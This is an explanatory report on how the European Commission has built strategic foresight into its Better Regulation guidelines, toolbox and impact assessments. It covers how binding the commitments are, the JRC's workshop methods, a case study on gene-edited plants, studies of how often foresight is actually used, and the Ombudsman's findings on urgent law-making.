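# Strategic foresight in the European Commission's Better Regulation rules and impact assessments

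## What did the Commission promise in 2021, and how binding is it?

Better Regulation is the European Commission's name for its rules on how it prepares, consults on, assesses and evaluates EU laws. The Commission is the EU's executive and has, in principle, the exclusive right to propose legislation, so the analysis its staff do beforehand reaches the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, along with the draft law. On 29 April 2021 the Commission promised to build strategic foresight into that analysis. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform decisions now. The promise is in the Commission's *Better regulation* (2021), a policy paper known as a Communication, numbered COM(2021) 219. In November 2021 the Commission followed it with guidelines for staff and a much longer manual of numbered tools, the toolbox, in which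 Tool #20 covers foresight.

### How a proposal comes about

Work on a new law starts in one of the European Commission's departments, called Directorates-General or DGs, which becomes the lead DG. Under the *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), the lead DG needs political approval before it starts substantial work. It then publishes a call for evidence, usually with a twelve-week public consultation, and works with an interservice group of other departments, which comment on its work. If the initiative is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and the Commission has a choice between options, the lead DG must also write an impact assessment.

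An impact assessment is a report of up to 40 pages, plus annexes. European Commission staff use it to answer seven questions: what the problem is, why the EU should act, what it should achieve, what the options are, what effects each option would have and on whom, how the options compare, and how the Commission will monitor the result. They measure effects against a baseline, which describes what would happen without new EU action. The Commission asks for a "dynamic" baseline that changes over time with other policies and expected events, so every impact assessment already contains a claim about the future.

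In an evaluation, Commission staff judge a law already in force on five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and EU added value (results that member states could not have achieved alone). A fitness check does the same for a group of related laws. The Commission's principle is to evaluate a law before revising it, and in 2021 it said that over 80% of its impact assessments for revisions were based on an evaluation.

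According to the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the drafts, has nine full-time members, five from the Commission's own services (including the chair) and four from outside, and takes no instructions. It scrutinises every impact assessment, every fitness check and some evaluations. Its opinion on an impact assessment can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. Without a positive opinion, the lead DG may not open the formal round of comment among departments that precedes adoption. After two negative opinions, only the vice-president responsible for Better Regulation can let the proposal go on. The Board has much less power over evaluations, because a DG doesn't have to resubmit one after a negative opinion. The Board also has no say over political aims, and the College of Commissioners, which takes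 the final decision, may choose a different option from the preferred one in the impact assessment.

### Foresight before 2021

Foresight is different from forecasting, though people often confuse the two. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' manual *Toolkit for Applied Strategic Foresight* defines forecasting as projecting future conditions from past and present data, typically assuming that an observed relationship will continue. A forecaster asked about electric cars might extend the sales curve to 2035 and report one market share with a margin of error. Someone doing foresight would describe several possible futures, perhaps one with very cheap batteries and one in which a trade conflict cuts off the supply of battery minerals, and ask whether the same law would work in each. The European Commission calls this "wind-tunnelling" a policy on its web page *Strategic foresight*,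 after the way engineers test a car body.

The Commission's documents also refer repeatedly to megatrends and horizon scanning. A megatrend is a long-term, global driver of change, such as ageing, that is already visible and likely to continue. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of something new.

Foresight became a political priority for the Commission in 2019, as Anghel (2024) notes in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. That year Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission President, gave Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič a portfolio covering foresight and relations with the other EU institutions. In its first Strategic Foresight Report, published in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Commission focused on resilience, which it analysed in four dimensions: social and economic, geopolitical, green, and digital. Šefčovič's portfolio also gave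 him the final decision, under the Better Regulation rules, on proposals whose impact assessments the Board had rejected twice.

### The Communication of April 2021

The Commission gave foresight three paragraphs in the Communication. Its motive was the pandemic, which in its view had shown that the EU "must do more to anticipate the challenges of tomorrow". The Commission named faster technological change, hyperconnectivity and demographic shifts as megatrends to take into account, and it expected foresight to show where EU policies support or undercut one another.

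The commitments come in the last of the three paragraphs, and their wording ranges from "will" to "could". Foresight "will become an integral part" of Better Regulation. Where a policy area is "subject to rapid structural change", staff writing an impact assessment, a fitness check or a major evaluation "will take account to the extent possible of major trends", including those in the Strategic Foresight Reports. Evaluations and fitness checks "will consider" whether a policy stays relevant given possible future developments. Public consultations "could also include" questions about the future. The Board "will take the more prominent role of strategic foresight into account". In a separate passage on the pandemic, the Commission asked that the problem definition, the baseline and the assessment of options reflect longer-term effects "identified by foresight".

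The central commitment is narrower than "integral part" suggests. It covers only fast-changing policy areas, which it does not list, and applies only as far as possible. It also concerns trends. A trend such as ageing points in one direction, so a DG can take account of it by citing a single population projection, which is forecasting rather than foresight. The commitment does not require anyone to set out more than one future. The wording on evaluations, which refers to "possible future developments", comes closer to foresight.

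The Commission's press material was in one respect more ambitious than the Communication itself, which contains no plan for shared reference scenarios. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Better Regulation Communication* applies foresight to impact assessments and major evaluations for "key strategic initiatives", but also says that shared reference scenarios "may serve as a common future framework for policy proposals". If every DG tested its proposals against the same few futures, the results would be comparable across departments.

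The other new measures of April 2021 came with more detailed rules and timetables. Under "one in, one out", the Commission offsets any administrative costs that a proposal adds for people or businesses, such as the cost of filing reports, by removing equivalent costs, normally in the same policy area. It may report the saving a year late, find it in another policy area or, in exceptional cases, exempt the proposal. The Commission planned to pilot the rule in the second half of 2021, apply it from its 2022 work programme, report on it every year and take stock in 2023.

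The digital and sustainability commitments were also specific. Staff would check the preferred option in each impact assessment against "digital by default", a preference for digital ways of delivering services and complying with rules, and "do no significant harm", which protects environmental goals. In the memorandum attached to every legislative proposal, they would also explain how the proposal met the "do no significant harm" principle and what it contributed to the EU's digital aims. By contrast, the three paragraphs on foresight contain no starting date, reporting duty or review.

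The Istituto Affari Internazionali, a think tank in Rome, welcomed the turn to law-making based on foresight. Analysts writing for the European Parliament in 2022 wanted a deeper change, away from cost-benefit analysis as the key criterion and towards sustainability and resilience. The European Commission had already taken the opposite position in the Communication: "The main test will remain whether the benefits outweigh the costs".

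The choice of criterion matters for foresight because of how analysts add up costs and benefits. They discount later effects. At a rate of 3% a year, for example, a benefit worth €100 in thirty years counts for about €41 today. A benefit that appears in only one of several scenarios is even harder to include, whereas officials can estimate the cost of a new reporting duty fairly easily. The Commission partly addresses this problem by letting staff weigh costs and benefits qualitatively where they have no figures.

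### What the guidelines require and what the toolbox advises

By November the wording had become softer. The table sets the passages on foresight in the Communication beside those in the guidelines.

| Where foresight comes in | Communication, April 2021 | Guidelines, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | "will take account to the extent possible of major trends" | "using foresight elements and scientific advice, where appropriate"; for major initiatives, insights from foresight "should inform the analytical process" |
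| Evaluations and fitness checks | "will consider the long-term relevance of policies" | "considering also elements of strategic foresight" |
| Public consultations | "could also include foresight-related questions" | No mention; digital and environmental aspects are included where relevant |
| The Board's scrutiny | "will take the more prominent role of strategic foresight into account" | No mention |

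The European Commission does not include foresight in its list of what a final impact assessment report "must contain at least". The list covers the social, economic and environmental impacts, who will feel them, and the effects on small businesses, competitiveness and fundamental rights. It also includes "do no significant harm", "digital by default", the European Climate Law, the UN's sustainable development goals and the results of the consultation. Several of these items appeared alongside foresight in the Commission's commitments of April 2021. Foresight is also missing from the points that staff should cover in the explanatory memorandum, so Parliament and the Council receive no standard statement on whether anyone used it.

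Officials must still look ahead. Every impact assessment must answer the seven questions, including how the problem is likely to develop over the long term and how future-proof the options are. Every evaluation must address whether the law still fits current and future needs. The Commission did not prescribe a method, so an official can answer with a scenario exercise, a trend projection or a paragraph of informed opinion and remain within the guidelines.

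The toolbox does not settle how binding the promise is. The European Commission tells its staff that some elements of the toolbox are mandatory, that many tools are "advisory in nature", and that they should use it "selectively and with common sense". According to *EC - Better Regulation Toolbox 2021*, a summary by LUMSA, a university in Rome, staff must apply a tool if it is linked to a requirement of the guidelines, to the Commission's working methods or to a political commitment. The Communication's commitment was to take account of trends "to the extent possible". One could argue that this political commitment makes Tool #20 compulsory wherever a policy area is changing fast, but the toolbox does not make the commitment itself any stricter.

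The European Commission's *Better regulation* web page lists the guidelines of November 2021 and the toolbox of 1 December 2025 as current, but the Commission announced in April 2026 that it would gradually change both.

### Who decides, and what happens if a DG ignores foresight

In practice, the lead DG decides whether Tool #20 applies to its file. The DG's own Better Regulation unit advises, the interservice group can press for more, and the Secretariat-General, the Commission's coordinating department, answers questions of interpretation. The DG needs formal permission only to depart from the required procedure. The European Commission names three main cases: revising a law without evaluating it first, omitting an impact assessment, and omitting a required public consultation. Each requires the agreement of the vice-president responsible for Better Regulation or, later in the process,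 of the Secretariat-General, and the DG must record the exception in the published documents. Leaving out foresight is not one of these cases and, because foresight is not worded as a "must", a DG can apparently omit it without asking permission or recording an exception.

That leaves the Board, which can criticise a draft for neglecting the future. The DG must then take the comment into account. But the Board bases its opinions on the guidelines' requirements, so it would struggle to justify a negative opinion just because a draft lacked foresight.

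Outsiders have even less basis for enforcing the guidelines. The European Commission describes them as internal instructions that "cannot be construed as legally binding rules" or as legal commitments to anyone outside. It relied on that position when civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The groups objected that the Commission had cited urgency to propose changes to corporate due diligence rules, the law on migrant smuggling and the Common Agricultural Policy without impact assessments.

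The Commission argued that the rules do not constrain its discretion and expressly allow exemptions, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission needs some latitude to decide what is urgent, but held that an institution limits its own discretion by publishing internal rules. She found that the three cases together amounted to maladministration.

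The practical effect was modest. The agricultural changes had become law in May 2024, two months after the proposal. According to the complainants, the document meant to stand in for the impact assessment appeared seven months after that. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), the European Ombudsman noted that the Commission had agreed to record and explain future exemptions, found its plans still too unclear, and closed the cases, promising to monitor the matter.

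None of these complaints concerned foresight. But if omitting a whole impact assessment leads to a critical finding and better record-keeping, a DG that omits one advisory tool from an impact assessment is unlikely to face serious consequences from outside the Commission.

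## How is foresight supposed to enter an impact assessment, and what does the JRC do?

Tool #20 takes up four of the more than 600 pages in the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023), and a table of megatrends fills much of the second page. The December 2025 edition keeps the tool's number and title. The Commission marks the whole chapter around it as updated but doesn't list the changes tool by tool. The table of contents shows one change: Tool #21, which covered "sectoral competitiveness" in 2023, is now the "competitiveness check", previously an appendix. In the *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025), the chapter on methods begins only four pages later than it did in 2023. That suggests a light revision overall, but Tool #20 is short enough that it could have changed a good deal without affecting the page count.

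### Tool #20 step by step

In the 2023 edition, the Commission wrote that impact assessments "should take account of megatrends" and that staff should use the findings "in a proportionate way", but it gave no test for deciding when an assessment needs foresight. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, is more specific. *Foresight for Better Regulation in the European Commission* (Stoermer, 2022), a slide presentation from the JRC's Competence Centre on Foresight, recommends foresight for policies that face challenges "on a longer time horizon" and suggests looking 10 to 20 years ahead.

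This criterion differs from the one in the April 2021 Communication, which was rapid structural change. Pension systems change slowly but face their main problems decades from now, while a market for consumer gadgets can change completely in three years. A DG regulating gadgets would fall under the 2021 commitment, but it could reasonably conclude from the JRC's criterion that foresight was not meant for its work.

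The method has three steps, A to C. To illustrate them, suppose the Commission is preparing a law to reduce crop losses from drought.

In Step A, staff pick the relevant megatrends or scenarios and consider how these could change the problem. For the drought law, they might choose climate change, which makes droughts more frequent, and urbanisation, which increases competition for water. The results go into the problem definition and the baseline. This complicates the baseline, which normally describes one future, because foresight produces several. The European Commission noted that scenarios are "closely linked" to baselines, but Tool #20 contains no instructions for combining the two. A sensible official would probably use the most likely future as the baseline and test the options against the others.

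Step B concerns the objectives. Staff work out which aspects of the problem would change and which groups it would affect more or less, then condense this into a few "key challenges". For example, they might conclude that the main danger in fifteen years will be several dry years in a row rather than single dry summers, and that small farms without savings will suffer most. The law's objective would then shift from reducing average losses to keeping farms in business through long droughts.

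In Step C, staff design options that meet those challenges, look for weaknesses in the other options and try to fix them. They also consider whether an option could affect the trend itself. For instance, subsidised irrigation might use so much groundwater that it worsens the scarcity.

The method is vague about how staff should choose between options. The Commission wanted the findings to appear in the "policy options and their assessment", but Step C ends with the design of the options. Stoermer lists the problem definition, the objectives and the impacts as the sections of the report that should change, but not the section comparing the options. A DG could therefore follow the advice in every earlier section and still rank its options against a single baseline.

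### Megatrends, scenarios and stress tests

Megatrend analysis is the default method. The JRC maintains a list of 14 megatrends on its Megatrends Hub, which the Commission reproduced in Tool #20:

- **Environment and resources:** climate change and environmental degradation, resource scarcity, growing consumption
- **Population:** urbanisation, demographic imbalances, migration, shifting health challenges
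- **Economy and society:** inequalities, the changing nature of work, new forms of education, faster technological change and hyperconnectivity
- **Power and security:** the growing influence of the east and south, new systems of governing, a changing security paradigm

A fixed list is quick to use and helps users catch obvious things they might otherwise overlook. But it can easily lead them into forecasting, because some entries in the 2023 table give a single projection, such as a world population of 8.5 billion by 2030.

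Tool #20 defines scenarios as "plausible consistent pictures of the future" that describe the setting in which a policy will have to work. According to the European Commission, building them takes interviews, analysis and modelling. In 2023 the Commission treated them as an optional addition to megatrends and warned that they take time and resources. It suggested that DGs that cannot build their own use existing work, such as its climate scenarios for 2050 or the 2021 Ageing Report. However, the Ageing Report consists of economic and budgetary projections up to 2070, so a DG that uses it may again end up with a forecast.

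In horizon scanning, which comes earlier in the process, analysts collect early signs of change and then judge which deserve attention. Tool #20 does not describe this method, although the Commission allowed staff to use other approaches "where relevant". Horizon scanning probably helps most before an impact assessment begins, when a DG is still deciding whether there is a problem to solve.

In a stress test, staff test each option against each scenario and note where the option fails. Stoermer also mentions a variant from the European Parliament's research service, which tests policies against "wild cards", unlikely events with very large effects.

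For example, suppose the drought law has two options. Under option A, the EU subsidises reservoirs at a cost of €400 million over twenty years. Under option B, it subsidises drought-tolerant crops at a cost of €500 million. All the figures are invented.

| Net benefit over 20 years, € million (invented) | Baseline: single dry summers | Alternative: droughts lasting several years |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: reservoirs | 500 | −150 |
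| Option B: drought-tolerant crops | 300 | 200 |

An official who works only with the baseline will recommend option A, the reservoirs, because it comes out €200 million ahead. In the other future, the reservoirs run dry, option A loses money, and option B is better by €350 million.

If the probability of the long droughts is *p*, the expected net benefit is 500 − 650*p* for option A, the reservoirs, and 300 − 100*p* for option B. The two are equal when *p* is about 36%, and below that the reservoirs still have the higher expected net benefit. The official's recommendation may still be right, but the scenario shows that it depends on an assumption about rainfall that the single baseline had hidden.

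Foresight scenarios usually come without probabilities, so staff would more likely look for an option that does acceptably in both columns, which here is option B. They could also go back to Step C and combine a smaller reservoir programme with some support for crops. An ordinary sensitivity analysis, which varies one assumption at a time, would reveal the same weakness if someone thought to vary rainfall that much. A scenario prompts analysts to consider such a large change, and to vary food prices, energy costs and farm incomes along with rainfall.

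### Evaluations

The three steps are for impact assessments. For evaluations and fitness checks, the European Commission provided a single paragraph in 2023, which focuses on whether the law is still relevant today and will "be relevant tomorrow". Staff should consider how future changes and uncertainties may affect the law's relevance, coherence and effectiveness, whereas Stoermer links foresight only to relevance.

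Foresight fits most naturally into the part of an evaluation that assesses relevance, because a law can have met all its aims and still be about to lose its purpose. Evaluators judge effectiveness largely from what has already happened, so rules on public payphones could have scored well on it in the 1990s, just as mobile phones were making them pointless. The Commission also suggested testing existing laws against scenarios to see which need revision. This would be especially useful where an evaluation leads straight into an impact assessment, because staff could use the same scenarios for both.

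### What the JRC offers

The Secretariat-General coordinates foresight across the Commission, and the JRC provides the know-how. Within the JRC, the EU Policy Lab does this work, and it also covers design and behavioural insights. The Lab offers departments anything from a half-day session to a series of sessions throughout the policy cycle.

The Joint Research Centre's *Foresight menu*, published in 2025, matches seven policy needs to suitable methods for officials who don't know what to ask for. The needs include setting priorities, spotting risks early and testing policies "for long-term resilience and robustness". The European Commission's *Collection of Foresight Engagement Tools* contains workshop kits for departments, including risk cards for discussing several crises at once and a simulation game that teaches people to think in scenarios. The kits on megatrends and on reference scenarios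 matter most for impact assessments.

The megatrends workshop takes about three hours. In Tool #20, the Commission recommended a group of four to eight colleagues from related policy fields, possibly with outside experts. Stoermer envisages members of the interservice group taking part. Beforehand, the organisers set a time horizon of at least ten years and define the initiative's underlying problem. For the EU scheme that supplies schools with fruit, vegetables and milk, Stoermer gives the example of "eating habits of children". With this framing, participants can discuss family life, advertising and food prices as well as the scheme's own rules.

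Participants then select megatrends, including relevant ones they had been less aware of, and work out the consequences of each for the problem. They use these to determine how the problem would change and what that means for the objectives and options. In 2023 the Commission advised holding the workshop before a DG writes the terms of reference for its external study and plans its baseline and modelling. This timing makes sense because a contractor will rarely model a future scenario that the contract doesn't include.

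The second kit uses four reference foresight scenarios for the EU's place in the world in 2040, called Storms, End game, Struggling synergies and Opposing views. They differ in such things as which powers and technologies dominate and how societies have responded to climate change. The JRC has thus supplied the common set of futures that the Commission's press material suggested in 2021. However, the scenarios are too broad to include estimates of such things as the demand for seed potatoes, so a DG must first translate them into its own field.

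Stoermer allows two three-hour workshops for the scenarios, plus desk research. Participants first identify the main challenges and the most affected groups in each scenario, then rate how each option would perform in it. They look for options that perform well in almost all four scenarios and discuss whether to adapt the rest or invent new ones. Finally, they draw up an action plan that sorts measures into those to take now, those to reject, those that depend on monitoring future developments and those that need a contingency plan.

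The ratings in Stoermer's template are plus and minus signs. Such a grid is quick to produce and easy to discuss, but it does not fit directly into a comparison of costs and benefits in euros. Someone in the lead DG still has to turn "performs badly in Storms" into a changed estimate, or at least a written argument against the option.

### The workshop on new genomic techniques

On 15 February 2022 the JRC held a megatrends workshop for a proposal on gene-edited plants. The Commission's health and food safety department, DG SANTE, led the work on the proposal. It covers plants made with two new genomic techniques, a term for methods of altering an organism's genes developed since 2001, when the EU adopted the core of its present law on genetically modified organisms. In targeted mutagenesis, breeders change DNA at chosen points without inserting foreign genes, and in cisgenesis they insert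 genes from a plant that could cross with the original. The proposal would set lighter rules for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding.

The subject suited foresight well because such plants take a long time to reach the market. Breeders estimated an average of 16.5 years under the existing rules, including research and development, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (SWD(2023) 412). A breeder starting in 2023 would therefore begin selling in about 2040.

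The timing was also fairly good, since the workshop took place before both the public consultation and the external study. But the study started only weeks after the workshop, in March 2022, so DG SANTE had probably already written the study's terms of reference.

Participants judged four of the 14 megatrends highly relevant:

- aggravating resource scarcity
- shifting health challenges
- climate change and environmental degradation
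- continuing urbanisation

They also identified trust, which is not on the JRC's list, as a major element in the future of the techniques.

The workshop appears in the impact assessment at the end of the problem definition, in a section on whether the problem will persist. In a three-sentence paragraph there, the European Commission writes that climate change, environmental degradation and resource scarcity could create new challenges for food supply, and that the new techniques could help food systems adapt. Health, urbanisation and trust appear only in the footnote to that paragraph, which also dates the workshop. The Commission does not mention the workshop in the objectives, two sections later, or in the annex that lists the evidence behind the report, although that annex does include the JRC's case studies on wheat, potatoes and other crops.

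Climate and health are prominent elsewhere in the document, but that is weak evidence of the workshop's influence, because the Commission had already linked these techniques to the European Green Deal, its environmental programme, in a 2021 study. The document cites the megatrends in only one passage, to support a case for action that DG SANTE was already making.

The workshop's most original finding concerned trust, and DG SANTE seems to have given it too little weight at first. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the draft a negative opinion in March 2023, thirteen months after the workshop, partly because it found that the report did not sufficiently assess the impact on consumer trust. The Board wanted DG SANTE to discuss the risk that the benefits would never materialise if consumers stayed away. DG SANTE then added survey evidence and rewrote the sections on consumers, and the Board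 gave a positive opinion with reservations in May. In its account of these changes, the Commission credits the Board's recommendations and does not mention the workshop.

A stress test could have quantified the point about trust. The JRC modelled two adoption rates for disease-resistant potatoes, but the European Commission estimated breeders' total savings from one hypothetical scenario, in which they submit ten notifications under the lighter procedure and five applications for authorisation each year. The notifications alone would save them between €99.5 million and €111.7 million a year. If consumer distrust reduced the notifications to two a year, the same calculation would give savings of about €20 million to €22 million.

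## Is the guidance followed?

*Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026) examined 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025, the largest sample in any study of how the Commission uses foresight. The study, written for the Commission's research department, was mainly about innovation. It assessed whether staff follow Tool #22, the toolbox chapter on research and innovation, which also recommends foresight.

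Renda and colleagues searched the impact assessments with AI-assisted text analysis and scored each one. An assessment got 1 if foresight informed an analytical choice, such as the baseline or the design of the options. It got 0.5 if staff only described future developments, without structured analysis, and 0 if it showed no sign of foresight. They also scored the problem definition, baseline, options and treatment of uncertainty separately.

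They found explicit references to foresight, horizon scanning, scenarios or megatrends in 66 impact assessments, or 30%. In about 15–20% of the sample (about 33 to 44 documents), staff used such concepts to shape the baseline or the options. Horizon scanning for specific developments, such as new technologies, was almost absent. Departments also didn't develop alternative scenarios and test their options against them, which would have exposed the weakness of the reservoirs in the drought example.

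### What the 30% measures

The 30% is not a compliance rate, partly because the sample includes almost two years of impact assessments that staff wrote before Tool #20 was introduced in November 2021. If, for illustration, 60 of the 219 impact assessments came from that period and none of them mentioned foresight, the share among the rest would be 42%. The 2021 commitment also covers only policy areas in rapid structural change, and Renda and colleagues did not score whether each impact assessment concerned such an area. They judged 65–70% of the impact assessments to be at least moderately relevant to innovation, but a file can be relevant to innovation without its policy area changing fast, and vice versa.

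The figure also overstates the use of foresight, because it includes trivial references. In the impact assessment on industrial emissions, staff mention horizon scanning only as a subject on which the Commission will later write guidance. In the one on disclosure rules for investment products, staff cite the 2023 Strategic Foresight Report for an estimate that the EU needs about €620 billion a year in extra green investment. In the one on civil protection, staff repeatedly call for more foresight in preparing for disasters but do not base their own analysis on it.

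The word "scenario" causes a similar problem. For a proposal on freight that combines road with rail or water, transport officials built their baseline on the EU Reference Scenario 2020, a set of long-term projections. Renda and colleagues praise this as good practice but note that the projections do not come from foresight methods.

Foresight does not do badly compared with other tools in the same sample, including some with much stronger political backing. Staff applied the SME test, which covers effects on small and medium-sized businesses, in 33.5% of the impact assessments, and explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation in 18%. The Commission introduced the competitiveness check in 2023, and 29 of the 80 later impact assessments (36%) included one.

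Renda and colleagues call the uptake of foresight "very significant, and growing over the years", though they give no yearly figures with that statement. They also report that most baselines extrapolate current trends without explicitly considering technological disruption or uncertainty, and that staff very rarely use foresight for sensitivity analysis. These findings are compatible because most of the growth comes from references to the Strategic Foresight Reports. Adding a reference is much quicker than building a second baseline, which can take weeks of modelling.

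Such a citation arguably satisfies the 2021 commitment on major trends, but most references Renda and colleagues describe fall short of the three steps in Tool #20.

### Standard wording and real use

References to foresight can become routine. DG MOVE, the transport department, describes its use of foresight in almost the same words in two impact assessments, one from 2023 on the maximum weights and dimensions of lorries and buses and one from 2025 on roadworthiness tests. Both times, it writes that the analysis "incorporates throughout all its dimensions relevant foresight tools" and mentions anticipating trends and building a robust, future-proof evidence base.

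The sentence would fit any proposal. In the impact assessment on weights and dimensions, DG MOVE adds that the megatrend of climate change is relevant to the slow uptake of zero-emission lorries, which anyone working on these lorries already knew. For a proposal on information services for inland shipping, officials combined megatrends with population projections from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and growth figures from the 2021 Ageing Report. Both sets of figures are forecasts, which give the baseline only one future.

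Renda and colleagues judge the roadworthiness document more favourably, counting it among the cases where foresight contributed to the analysis. But according to the Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026), many national delegations doubted that the benefits outweighed the costs across member states, and they questioned some of the assumptions and estimates. These doubts were not about foresight, but they suggest that readers can learn little about the quality of the evidence from the sentence about a robust evidence base.

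The impact assessment for the EU Talent Pool, a planned platform to match employers in the EU with jobseekers from outside it, is a better example. Staff used a foresight analysis of four sectors by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. Renda and colleagues judge that this seems to have had more influence on how staff understood the problem and its development, probably because the analysis was about the proposal's own subject. Whether the EU needs a recruitment platform depends on which workers it will lack, which a study of particular sectors can help show but a general megatrend such as "demographic imbalances" can't. However, Renda and colleagues do not report that anyone tested the options against several possible future labour markets.

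They also point to an impact assessment outside their sample, for the European Competitiveness Fund, in which staff used quantitative scenario simulation. Such simulation could help staff turn workshop ratings into estimates in euros.

### Earlier studies and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The gap between accepting foresight and using it was visible early on. In *What is the role of foresight in impact assessment?*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Radaelli and Taffoni (2022) called it uncontroversial that foresight and impact assessment are "not foes, but friends", though they found it less obvious how the two should work together. They argue about what foresight can add and do not measure how often staff use it.

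Two years later, Anghel analysed 63 impact assessments from January 2020 to December 2023 in a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, which let her compare the periods before and after foresight became a Better Regulation tool. The number of assessments with a foresight component rose progressively, but departments differed greatly in method, clarity and consistency.

Dedicated foresight studies supported nine of the 63 (14%). The JRC carried out most of these studies, and outside contractors did two. A dedicated study is a stricter test than a reference because it takes time and money. The 14% share is close to the 15–20% in which Renda and colleagues saw foresight shape the baseline or the options. This may be a coincidence, since the two analyses measured different things and Anghel covered only part of the Commission's output in those years. She concluded that the Commission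 should conduct such studies systematically wherever foresight adds value to the subject.

In 2025 the same research service published a study of 143 impact assessments from 2019 to 2024. The results that Renda and colleagues report from it concern innovation and competitiveness rather than foresight, but they are a useful comparison. The share of impact assessments with a detailed analysis of competitiveness rose from around 47% in 2020–2022 to 67% in 2023–2024, which the research service attributed to the Commission's renewed interest in competitiveness and to the new competitiveness check. Practice can evidently change within a few years when political leaders want a particular analysis and the rules set out what it must contain. Foresight had some political support, but the rules gave very little detail on what a foresight analysis must contain.

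The Regulatory Scrutiny Board comments on foresight, although the guidelines do not tell it to. According to Anghel, the Board stressed in its opinions that staff should use foresight consistently throughout an impact assessment, including in the problem definition and the policy options. That is a sensible criticism of documents that mention a megatrend once and do not use it again.

The Board also raises related points without using the word. Renda and colleagues found that it criticised shortcomings relevant to innovation in 54 of the 219 cases, particularly in the treatment of market dynamics and technological change. The Board scrutinised only three impact assessments in 2024, during the transition between two Commissions, which is too few to show a recent trend.

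Departments may neglect foresight more from lack of time than from lack of interest. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists foresight among a growing number of analytical requirements, along with the SME test, climate checks and cost offsetting. Impact assessments now easily run to hundreds of pages with their annexes, and Bruegel asks whether the essential parts have suffered. If so, asking every department for four scenarios could weaken those parts further.

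Bruegel suggests centres of expertise that keep the evidence for each policy area up to date. Renda and colleagues also suggest regular reports on whole sectors, including future scenarios, that departments could use for each new law. They would also like staff to use backcasting, in which analysts start from a desired future and work back to the measures needed to reach it. Sector reports seem the more practical idea, because an official with six months to write an impact assessment could reuse existing scenarios.

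### Proposals without an impact assessment

Tool #20 is of little use for proposals without an impact assessment. In 2025 the Commission presented 116 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide together. According to the Council, 38 of them (33%) came with an impact assessment. The average since 2014 is 47%, with a peak of 67% in 2017 and a low of 15% in 2024. The 38 proposals share about 20 impact assessments, because one assessment can cover several proposals, and one in 2025 covered eleven.

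If the year's impact assessments mentioned foresight as often as those Renda and colleagues sampled, only about one in ten legislative proposals that year came with any reference to it. This estimate is rough, and the true share may be higher if the use of foresight is still growing.

The 33% needs the same caution as the 30%, because some proposals only codify existing law or carry out an international agreement, and the Commission's rules do not require an impact assessment for those. A fairer test is the 48 proposals from the Commission's annual work programmes, for which an impact assessment is the general rule. Of these, 23 had an impact assessment. Another 23 had a staff working document, a less formal paper in which the Commission sets out its evidence, usually after the proposal. The other two had neither, though the Commission gave reasons.

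The Commission attributes the large number of such papers to its omnibus and simplification proposals, which it considers politically urgent. An omnibus is a single proposal that amends several laws. None of the first ten omnibus packages had an impact assessment. Some governments could accept this for proposals that only simplify existing law, but pointed out that omnibus proposals also contain new policy.

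European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho examined one of these packages, Omnibus I, together with the proposals on migrant smuggling and farming. She found maladministration because the Commission had interpreted urgency broadly, had not justified it sufficiently to the public, and had no procedure to keep urgent law-making transparent and based on evidence. The Commission had also not kept proper records of whether its proposals were consistent with the EU's climate goals. She recommended that it define urgency and set up a procedure for urgent files.

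In its Omnibus I proposal of February 2025, the Commission sought to weaken and postpone large companies' duties to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment. The directive imposing these duties had been adopted only the year before. The Commission argued that the economic climate had deteriorated and that companies needed relief before demanding obligations took effect. The complainants replied that, if circumstances had changed so much, the Commission could not rely on its old impact assessment and should have gathered new evidence.

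The complainants have a point, but the Commission's argument also raises the question of whether the original assessment should have considered an economic downturn. A downturn is one of the easiest futures to imagine, and a stress test in 2022 could have included one. The Board had twice rejected that assessment, partly because it didn't show that the duties were proportionate. Testing them against a weak economy might have led the Commission to propose lighter duties from the start, or to justify the original ones better.

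The Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026. Anjinho called the reply constructive overall in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman welcomes Commission's constructive reply to urgent decision making findings* (2026). MLex's *EU Commission defends urgent lawmaking in response to watchdog probe* (2026) reports, however, that the Commission defended its use of urgency in all three cases. When Anjinho closed the inquiry in June, she wrote that the Commission's later commitments had "not dispelled the Ombudsman's doubts", according to the environmental law group ClientEarth.

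### The reform of April 2026

The European Commission made some of those later commitments in its Communication *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (COM(2026) 380, 28 April 2026). It promised more impact assessments, but narrower ones. Staff will first use a "matrix of key impacts" to identify the effects that matter for a proposal, and these will determine how broad and deep the analysis is. Major initiatives will get a fuller analysis than targeted changes to existing laws.

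The Board will review more files than before. It will continue to give positive or negative opinions on major proposals, but will only recommend improvements to targeted ones.

For urgent files, the Commission now distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What the Commission plans to do |
|---|---|
| Urgent, with significant effects expected, and an impact assessment is feasible | Prepare an impact assessment, on which the Board makes recommendations |
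| Urgent, under the accelerated procedure generally | In principle, consult the public through a call for evidence |
| So urgent that normal standards cannot apply | Let the Commissioner responsible grant an exemption, and publish an analytical document within three months of the proposal |

The minimum content is new, but the three-month deadline already existed, and the Commission missed it in the farming case. The document must define the problem, set out the chosen approach and assess its key impacts, including costs, benefits and consistency with climate goals. The Commission does not ask for alternative options or a baseline, so staff could still mention a megatrend in the problem definition but would have nothing to compare in a stress test.

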